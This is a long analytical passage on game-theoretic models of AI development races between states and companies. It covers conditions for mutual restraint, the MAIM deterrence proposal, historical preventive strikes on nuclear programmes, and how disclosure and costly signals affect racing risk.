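In one of the paper's scenarios, *W* is 1 and *k* is about 4.5. Two evenly matched states then both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state does what it expects the other to do. The table compares this even race with one in which the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

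| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Evenly matched states | Clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both race or both pause | Front-runner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

With a clear front-runner, each row has only one equilibrium, which makes the outcome easier to forecast. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the front-runner's lead makes it willing to pause even if the laggard races, so the laggard can predict what it will do. However, when *C* is 2.5, the forecast is that only the laggard races.

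In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing without any risk of catastrophe, and it still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races. If both pause, one of them eventually wins safely. Under a moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence while it lasted. If each state valued that outcome at 0, racing alone would be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. Restraint could still be an equilibrium, but leaders would have to fear a catastrophe much more.

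Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite expert warnings since 2023, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence about the payoffs of the few leaders who would decide on a moratorium, since governments can fund both a safety institute and a race. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A summary for general readers, *The Selfish Moratorium*, treats whether the conditions for a pause now hold as a separate question.

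### Keeping pace with safety research

Real developers can change speed as they go and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models both possibilities. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower frontier development in September 2026. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its speeds over time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot influence.

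A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time. Until one happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's increases.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a pattern in which both firms always race at full speed with one they call pacing. Under pacing, when the firms are level on the threshold, both advance at speed *g* and face no danger. If one firm is ahead, it may slow down or pause while the other races to catch up, and then both pace.

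The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. A racing firm advances faster than a pacing one by 1 − *g*. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's extra progress cancels part of the gain from its own. If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth, since it suffers from the rival's progress either way. Comparing the hazard with these two amounts gives three possibilities:

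- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, the same rules apply to an equivalent constant hazard. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The equivalent hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so both equilibria are possible. For firms that start level on the threshold, the outcome is worth 0.40 to each if both pace and 0.345 if both race, but neither firm can secure the better outcome alone.

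Suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get from racing throughout. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.370. The leader therefore gains on average from slowing down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will do the same. An analyst would learn little at first about which the rival will do, because it races to catch up in both cases.

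Firms may also wait too long to slow down. Once they are above the threshold, they remain in danger until safety research catches up, even if they stop developing. If they are far enough above it, both prefer to keep racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the paper's discount rate, two equally advanced firms reach this point after racing for 0.12 units of time from the threshold. The average wait for a disaster is 1.1 units, so the opportunity for restraint may pass long before a disaster occurs.

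Faster safety research favours pacing by reducing how much speed a firm gains from racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* is above 0.55. But if the hazard rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* gets to full speed. This happens if each unit of distance adds 3 to the hazard and the other numbers are unchanged. As *g* rises, racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, so the danger falls along with the gain from racing. Pacing is also an equilibrium in this case, so faster safety research makes restraint safer to attempt but doesn't ensure it.

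This model assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, which is its biggest departure from real life. Real developers disagree about how much capability current safeguards can handle. A company that believes it is pacing may appear to a more worried rival to be racing, and the rival may respond by racing too.

### Patience and repeated rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. A round passes without AGI with probability *p*, and the countries then earn interim returns on AI. Each country receives *b* if both hold back and *d* if both accelerate, while one that accelerates alone receives *t*. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Mutual restraint lasts if

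*c* + *p*(*b* − *d*)/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*t* − *d*).

The left side is the loss from a breach, which is the shared harm from acceleration plus the returns forgone when restraint ends. The right side is the gain from the breach in the round when it occurs.

With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 10, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose *b* is 3, *d* is 2 and *t* is 5. If *p* is 0.2, the two sides of the inequality are 10.25 and 13.4, so a country gains by accelerating. If *p* is 0.6, they are 11.5 and 8.2, and both countries can keep holding back. The threshold for *p* is about 0.41, so restraint can continue as long as AGI has less than about a 59% chance of arriving in the current round.

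A long wait for AGI helps only if holding back earns more in the meantime. Suppose the returns are reversed, so that countries earn 3 each when both accelerate and 2 each when both hold back. With *p* at 0.9, the two sides become 1 and 3.4, and restraint fails even though AGI is probably many rounds away. Forecasters should therefore consider the income or growth each country expects from faster development before AGI arrives, as well as the final prize.

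The model keeps *p* fixed, but the chance that AGI arrives in a given round would probably rise as AGI came closer. Restraint would then be most fragile near the end of the race. If both sides foresaw this, restraint could fail even earlier, because the threat of ending cooperation tomorrow does little to deter defection when both expect cooperation to end anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, the same reasoning leads both sides to defect from the first round.

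Repetition instead makes the contest less stable in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The first game, between the United States and China, is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might make possible. Each addition increases the instability. When he finally includes accumulating shared risks, such as misuse, misaligned systems and proliferation, cooperation to limit the technology's spread may become possible.

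RAND published both papers, about six months apart. A forecaster who used only Root's early games would predict sabotage, while one who used the version of Abraham's game with patient players could predict lasting restraint. Both would need to check what the rivals gain from each round before treating a long contest as evidence for restraint.

### What decides between two equilibria

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they will race, and a 70% chance that they are in a stag hunt. From the payoffs alone, the analyst can conclude only that the chance of mutual racing is between 30% and 100%. More precise estimates of the prize or the accident risk may change the 30%, but the analyst still won't know what the rivals would do in a stag hunt.

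Whether incentives predict restraint depends partly on what each side thinks of the other, so the private judgments of a few leaders can matter more than anything an analyst can measure about chips or budgets.

The rivals' history can also determine whether they race. Under a grim trigger, companies hold back until one of them breaches that restraint, then race forever, so two pairs of companies with identical payoffs can behave differently if only one pair has had a breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a threat can sustain pacing when racing is a credible punishment and both firms always prefer pacing to racing. A company's promise to race if its competitors do may therefore help sustain restraint, so analysts would be wrong to treat every such promise as a sign of recklessness.

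The threat works only if rivals discover a breach soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh examine this by assuming that each firm's internal capability stays hidden until it deploys the model after a fixed delay. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the numbers above, a firm that secretly races would get 0.345 if its rival noticed immediately and 0.417 if the rival never noticed, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Secret racing becomes worthwhile when the delay exceeds about 0.61 units of time, a little over half the average wait for a disaster. By the time the rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead that the rival cannot remove.

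Embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who track development inside a company, could shorten this delay. If the danger is high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium, secrecy no longer threatens pacing, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if no one could see it. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

Inspections that reveal whether a state has breached an agreement can also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely, since civilian and military uses are hard to separate. They are more optimistic about arms control for superintelligence because a project to build it would need huge data centres that other countries could see from outside. They admit that detection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or make it much more efficient.

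### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

Many people who favour racing think that a rival would break any agreement. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful." The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, made a similar case after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, noting that Alibaba's chief executive had already announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company in a stag hunt would make the same announcement if it expected American companies to keep racing, so the announcement doesn't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

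A better argument concerns the payoff from racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at 2, far below the 10 from mutual restraint. A government that trusts its engineers might value racing alone more highly, because its rival's restraint would give it more time to make its system safe and then gain a decisive advantage. If it sets this payoff at 11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

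Leaders may also face different payoffs than their country does. Concentrated power endangers citizens, but it may attract the few leaders who expect to hold it. Those leaders could prefer racing alone to mutual restraint even if almost everyone they govern would prefer the reverse. The trust dilemma is therefore a more convincing description when leaders have to answer to the people who would bear the risk.

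Katzke and Futerman's best reply is that if a state raced alone, a rival that discovered the project would try to steal from it or attack it. The strength of this reply depends on whether the rival could do enough damage and would accept the risk of war.

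## When would a state sabotage or attack a rival's AI project?

In Tan's model, a state that fears its rival's AGI can respond only by deploying its own first. A real state could also try to stop the rival, for instance by corrupting its training runs or bombing its data centres. The main reason to expect such a preventive attack comes from political scientists' work on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

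### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) explained why they may fight anyway, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A state that is about to become much more powerful can't credibly promise not to use that power later, so its rival may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

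Suppose two states, one rising and one declining, share something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the declining state has an 80% chance of winning, and the winner keeps everything for both years. Each side loses 20 by fighting, so war is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to the declining state and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 to the rising one. Both would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 75 a year, since the declining state would get 150 in total and the rising state 50. But by the second year the rising state will be strong enough to secure 90 of the 100 by force, so it will have no reason to hand over 75. The most it can credibly offer is all 100 in the first year and 10 in the second. That total of 110 is less than the 140 the declining state expects from war, so the declining state attacks.

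The result depends on how much power shifts. If the declining state could still keep 60 in the second year, peace could be worth as much as 160 to it, and it wouldn't need to fight. Forecasters therefore need to know how much, and how suddenly, leaders expect AI to change the balance of power.

The shift in power would be enormous if AGI let its owner dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible if a rival can't commit in advance not to use AGI this way. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, similarly argue that no state could trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that AGI could help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control,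 which might eventually ease the problem. But this would help only if the tools for making commitments arrived before states began to fear domination.

A rising state that draws level with its rival may be less dangerous than people assume. *Unfair fights*, a study of nuclear programmes and preventive conflict, uses a bargaining model in which the risk is higher when the two states start far apart in power. This is a reason to expect less preventive violence between the United States and China, which are much more evenly matched than Israel and Syria.

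### When an attack pays

A state gains from attacking if

chance that the rival succeeds and exploits its success × loss if it does × chance that the attack prevents this > cost of attacking, including retaliation.

Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that its rival will build a decisive AI system and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it to dominate others, which gives a combined chance of 20%. The government puts its losses from domination at 1,000, and missile strikes on the rival's data centres would have a 30% chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of the strikes is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 60. The strikes would bring losses of 20 from weapons used, lost trade and condemnation, plus a 10% chance of a major war with losses of 800. The total expected loss is 20 + 0.1 × 800 = 100, which exceeds the expected benefit, so the government holds back.

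Doubling any input on the left side of the condition doubles the benefit, so which input matters most depends on how uncertain each one is. The table changes one input at a time, using invented ranges.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Net value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival succeeds and exploits it | 20% | 5% to 60% | −85 to 80 |
| Loss from domination | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | −70 to −10 |
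| Chance that the attack prevents it | 30% | 10% to 60% | −80 to 20 |
| Chance of a major war | 10% | 1% to 50% | 32 to −360 |

The decision to strike depends most on the chance of a major war. With the other inputs at their starting values, the strikes are worthwhile only if this chance is below 5%. Even at the original risk of war, the government would attack if it became at least 34% confident that the rival would succeed and exploit its success.

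Now suppose the government considers using malware to corrupt the rival's training runs. This might have only a 10% chance of preventing domination, so the expected benefit falls to 20. But if the operation itself adds 5 to the expected loss and a 1% risk of major war adds 8, the total is 13, and the government goes ahead. Forecasters should therefore estimate the chances of sabotage and open attack separately, because a government that isn't afraid enough to launch missiles may still use malware. They may never find out whether a forecast of sabotage was right, since a failed training run can have many causes.

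The condition compares attacking only with doing nothing, but a government may have better options, such as stealing the rival's research, speeding up its own or negotiating. An attack has to be better than all of them. Most attacks also only delay the rival. A six-month delay does little for the attacker unless it can use the time to catch up or reach an agreement, and the victim may become more determined to dominate.

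Waiting gives the government a clearer view of the danger but can make an attack less effective. By the time the chance that the rival will succeed and exploit its success reaches 60%, the rival may already have copied its model to many sites. If a strike then had only a 5% chance of working, its expected benefit would be 30, half of what it was at the start.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known prediction that states would sabotage one another's AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whatever the outcome, because a rival that lost control of the system would endanger everyone and one that kept control could overpower everyone else. They therefore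 expect states to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, perhaps starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state has less reason to bid for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states keep the arrangement stable by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing some outside scrutiny of them.

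MAIM is hard to test. If it works, no state bids for dominance and nobody attacks. The outcome would be the same if states never intended to attack, or if no one had come close to a decisive system.

Critics mostly doubt that rivals could tell when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, describes the red lines for AI as unclear and impossible to monitor. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI will probably become superintelligent through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single step would obviously justify a war.

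An unclear red line can still deter, because a developer that doesn't know how far it can safely go may stop early. But the developer is also more likely to cross it by accident. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that powerful states would be inclined to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy, and that stabilising measures could turn that inclination into deterrence. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would create the danger, but it doesn't define a red line.

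Outside scrutiny would help with part of the visibility problem. As Katzke and Futerman noted, other countries can see a huge data centre from outside. But they can't see how capable the system inside is, and Rendall and colleagues argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often very inaccurate. A government might know where every large cluster of chips is and still have little idea whether its rival is a month or five years from a decisive system. This makes the first input to the attack condition very uncertain.

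Even a government that knew when to attack might lack the means. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not have to hit them all if only a few sites could handle the largest training runs. It could also try to cut off its rival's chip supply instead. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. But cutting off the supply would hurt both sides, and the rival could keep using the chips it already had.

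The threat of attack might even speed up a race. Mazarr observes that a state could prevent a rival's attack if it reached superintelligence before the attack came. A developer that fears sabotage therefore has reason to work faster and more secretly, and so to do less safety testing. This effect is strongest when the developer thinks it is close to finishing.

Nuclear weapons make attacking a rival far more dangerous than it was for most states in the past. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash, find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over a feared shift in the balance of power during the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so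 again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A state has more reason to attack a rival's AI project if its leaders think superintelligence could neutralise their nuclear arsenal, for instance by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile. Fearon doubts that it could. In his essay for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that states could develop countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If leaders agree with him, preventive attack is less attractive. They have less to lose from a rival's success, because they could still deter an attack, and more to fear from starting a war.

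Leaders' beliefs therefore matter more than the technology. Burdette and Demelash of RAND set out the variables that could push a state towards preventive attack, and the pressure is strongest if its leaders believe that AI will be extremely powerful. Few leaders seem to believe this strongly enough to attack at present. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. He admits that one dramatic advance could change these views. A forecast that the risk will be low next year could therefore become outdated within weeks.

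As an alternative to MAIM, Mazarr recommends that both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't expect the pledges to achieve much alone, because the two countries trust each other so little. He also recommends that the United States disperse and harden its data centres, improve its intelligence and avoid falling far behind. In terms of the attack condition, hardening lowers the chance that an attack works, and keeping up lowers the chance that a rival can dominate. These measures would discourage an attack even if neither side believed the other's promises.

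### How often states attacked nuclear programmes

No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage. The closest large set of past cases is attacks on nuclear programmes, which also threatened to change the balance of power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that states had targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks happened during wars. British commandos and Allied aircraft attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991.

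Attacks outside a war were far rarer. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted two since 1941: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme (BESA Center, *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, 2025). The table combines these strikes with the cases in Fuhrmann's survey where a state considered an attack but did not carry it out. Each entry gives the potential attacker, then the target.

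| Target | Considered but not carried out | Carried out outside an existing war |
|---|---|---|
| Without nuclear weapons | US–China (early 1960s); Egypt–Israel (1967); Soviet Union–South Africa (1970s); India–Pakistan (1980s); Pakistan–India (1984); South Korea–North Korea (1991); US–North Korea (1994); US–Syria (2007) | Israel–Iraq (1981); Israel–Syria (2007); Israel–Iran (2025); US–Iran (2025) |
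| With nuclear weapons | US–Soviet Union (1950s); Soviet Union–China (1969); Libya–Israel (1981) | None |

Among pairs in which one state considered attacking a target without nuclear weapons, attacks followed in 4 of 12. Just before June 2025 the figure would have been 2 of 12, so a single conflict doubled the rate. Both figures probably overstate how likely a government is to attack once it considers doing so, because some governments must have considered attacks secretly and left no public record, and India considered attacking Pakistan several times but counts as one pair.

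No peacetime attack occurred in the three pairs where the target had nuclear weapons, although Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 war and missed. Three cases are too few to show that such attacks almost never happen. If each case had a 30% chance of an attack, the chance of seeing none would still be about a third (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The American case is also weak, since Fuhrmann reports only that some members of the elite called for strikes.

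### What predicted an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) analyses every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. It finds that states were more likely to do so when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. In practice, such countries were authoritarian and had already fought the attacker. Israel had fought both Iraq and Syria before raiding their nuclear plants, but it did not attack Algeria's.

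The same research found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. This is surprising because individual cases in Fuhrmann's survey suggest that these risks did matter. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared condemnation. President George W. Bush decided against bombing Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback."

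One possible explanation is that the analysis grouped attacks with cases where a state seriously considered attacking. A frightened government may plan an attack whatever the likely consequences, then abandon the plan when it has to decide. If so, evidence that a government is discussing an attack is a good indication of how threatened it feels, but a much weaker indication of whether it will attack.

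*Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) found that states faced a growing risk of attack as they came closer to acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the risk dropped sharply once they had them. But *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann) concluded that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, and that the successful ones came well before the threat was imminent. Governments may therefore be most tempted to attack when it is too late to achieve much.

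Iran provides a rare test of these predictors. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged that an attack on its nuclear facilities was less likely than media coverage implied, though they didn't rule one out. Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly, and Iran had spread the facilities over many sites, some of them possibly secret. No open attack on the facilities came for 13 years. Israel and Iran then exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, and the attack on the facilities followed in June 2025. A forecaster using past fighting as a predictor would have raised the probability of an attack after the first exchange. Dispersal gave the facilities less protection than Fuhrmann and Kreps had suggested.

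### From reactors to data centres

Two of these lessons probably apply to AI. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful use under international safeguards, so a data centre's commercial purpose may not protect it. A history of hostility between two states should also raise the estimated risk of sabotage or attack, since a government's fear of a new capability depends on what it thinks its rival would do with it.

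The record is a poor guide to how often the United States and China would attack each other's AI projects. Both have nuclear weapons, whereas every peacetime target was much weaker and had none. Israel could cripple the Iraqi and Syrian programmes by destroying one site in each, but AI researchers can copy a model's weights to another building in hours, so a bomb may destroy expensive chips and leave the model intact. A forecaster who starts from the one-in-three rate should lower it a great deal for an open attack on either country's data centres, even if one government is seriously considering it.

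Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons in Fuhrmann's survey targeted a non-democracy. This gives some reason to expect an American attack on a Chinese AI project, but not the reverse. Yet China has the stronger motive to attack as long as the United States is ahead.

Covert action has a longer record than peacetime bombing. According to Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. The Stuxnet malware, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, long before either country openly bombed Iran. This record fits the invented example, in which sabotage was worthwhile but a missile strike was not.

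States have already attacked data centres for other reasons. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. These sites provided cloud computing to customers in the region, so damaging them could do little to slow the leading American developers. Iran more likely meant to hurt American business and the Gulf states that host it than to delay AI development.

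These motives might be impossible to separate in a larger war. Most attacks on nuclear facilities came during wars that had started over something else, when the attacker had already accepted many of the risks and losses of fighting. If the United States and China were already at war over Taiwan, bombing a data centre would add much less risk than it would in peacetime.

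## What can signals reveal about a rival's next move?

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project needs to know how close the rival is to building a decisive system and what it would do with one. A company deciding how long to test its next model needs to know much the same about its competitors. Evidence of capability is usually easier to find than evidence of intentions, but it can make a race more dangerous, because rivals who learn that they are closely matched have more reason to cut back on safety.

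### How close is the rival?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, but only if the teams know one another's capabilities, which they call public information. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, a team doesn't even know its own, perhaps because nobody can yet tell which line of research will work.

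Suppose two teams have enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With no information, both choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth about *s*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain, ε*s*, equals the loss, ε/2, when *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

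When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, because a more capable team expects to be ahead and can take more precautions. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The table shows the chance of disaster when the leader's capability is 0.8.

| Rival's capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
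|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (close race) | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.2 (lopsided race) | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Moving from private to public information raises the risk from 60% to 90% in the close race and lowers it to 40% in the lopsided one. Over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 67% with either private or public information. With enmity at 0.5, public information is safer (42% compared with 56%). But if enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that ability matters more than cutting corners, private information is safer (33% compared with 42%). This is because private information is most dangerous when both teams are weak, and public information is most dangerous when they are close in capability. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close.

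Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer doesn't always win. If one state's performance exceeds the other's by *d*, it wins with probability

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*md*)],

where *m*, the decisiveness of the race, plays the same role as α in Polborn's model: the higher it is, the more a small lead matters. The table shows the results of solving the public-information case for two states with enmity of 1.

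| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk if one state's capability is 0.1 higher | Disaster risk if it is 0.6 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 42% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 46% |

When luck mostly decides the winner, neither state gains much by cutting corners. The little remaining risk comes from the state that is behind, so a lopsided race is slightly more dangerous than a close one. The close race is far more dangerous when a small lead is decisive.

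Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. In the setting that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when the decisiveness parameter, *m*, is above about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When *m* is lower, states are safer if they can see each other's capabilities, because they no longer fear a rival's hidden capabilities and gain little from small cuts to safety.

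An analyst who learns that a gap has closed should therefore find out whether the rivals also know and how much they think a small lead is worth. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft by the same researchers, suggests that an AI race is more decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods than if developers still have to find the right algorithm.

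Decisiveness is hard to measure, so Emery-Xu and colleagues propose watching how certain competitors sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government then spent heavily on the bomb and tested it despite fears about its safety. By analogy, a developer that starts giving confident dates for a breakthrough may be closer to cutting corners. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so growing certainty may not have been the main reason for these decisions.

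The same paper contrasts a public programme with a secret one. The Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it. South Africa's neighbours probably couldn't have built a bomb even if they had known. Publicity didn't help the Soviet Union when it exaggerated its missile production, because the United States responded by building faster.

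### Talk and costly signals

A rival's capabilities limit what it can do next, but its choice also depends on its type, meaning hidden characteristics such as its tolerance for risk. Most of what rivals say about their type is cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice, so a reckless actor can say it as easily as a cautious one. A costly signal is an action that requires a greater sacrifice from a reckless actor than from a cautious one.

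Political scientists call a signal a sunk cost if the actor pays for it at once, as when a company hires a large safety team. They call it tying hands if it costs little unless the actor later breaks its word, as when a company signs a contract with heavy penalties for skipping a test.

Bayes' rule shows how much a forecaster should learn from each signal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer is reckless. It then publishes a safety pledge, which 80% of reckless developers and 90% of cautious ones would do. The probability that it is reckless becomes

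(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 28%.

Suppose instead that the developer gives outside evaluators access to its models before release. Only 10% of reckless developers would do this, because the evaluators might discover their missing precautions, compared with 60% of cautious ones. The probability that the developer is reckless becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.45, or about 7%.

| Signal | Probability of recklessness if the developer sends it | If it doesn't |
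|---|---|---|
| Safety pledge | 28% | 46% |
| Access for evaluators | 7% | 49% |

Almost every developer makes the pledge, so its absence is more informative than its presence. If the two decisions are independent for each type of developer, one that both pledges and grants access is only slightly less likely to be reckless than one that only grants access (6% compared with 7%).

Forecasters usually want the probability of an act. In this example, a reckless developer has a 50% chance of skipping a promised test before its next release, and a cautious one has a 5% chance. If there is a 30% chance that the developer is reckless, the starting forecast is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%. The pledge lowers it to about 17%, and evaluator access lowers it to 8%. Access may also make the developer less likely to skip the test, because skipping is harder with outsiders watching, and 8% would then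 be too high.

These results depend heavily on the assumed percentages. If 40% of reckless developers would grant access, perhaps because they expect the evaluators to miss the problems, the probability of recklessness falls only to 22%. If a law requires every developer to grant access, granting it is no evidence of whether a developer is reckless, although the access may still prevent reckless moves.

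### Can a state prove that it would hold back?

A state might signal restraint to avoid a preventive attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince an adversary that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the adversary's survival.

One signalling game involves two states. The first is on course for a decisive advantage, and only it knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and the second state then either attacks or waits. If the second state waits, the first gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. A restrained state gains nothing from exploiting it.

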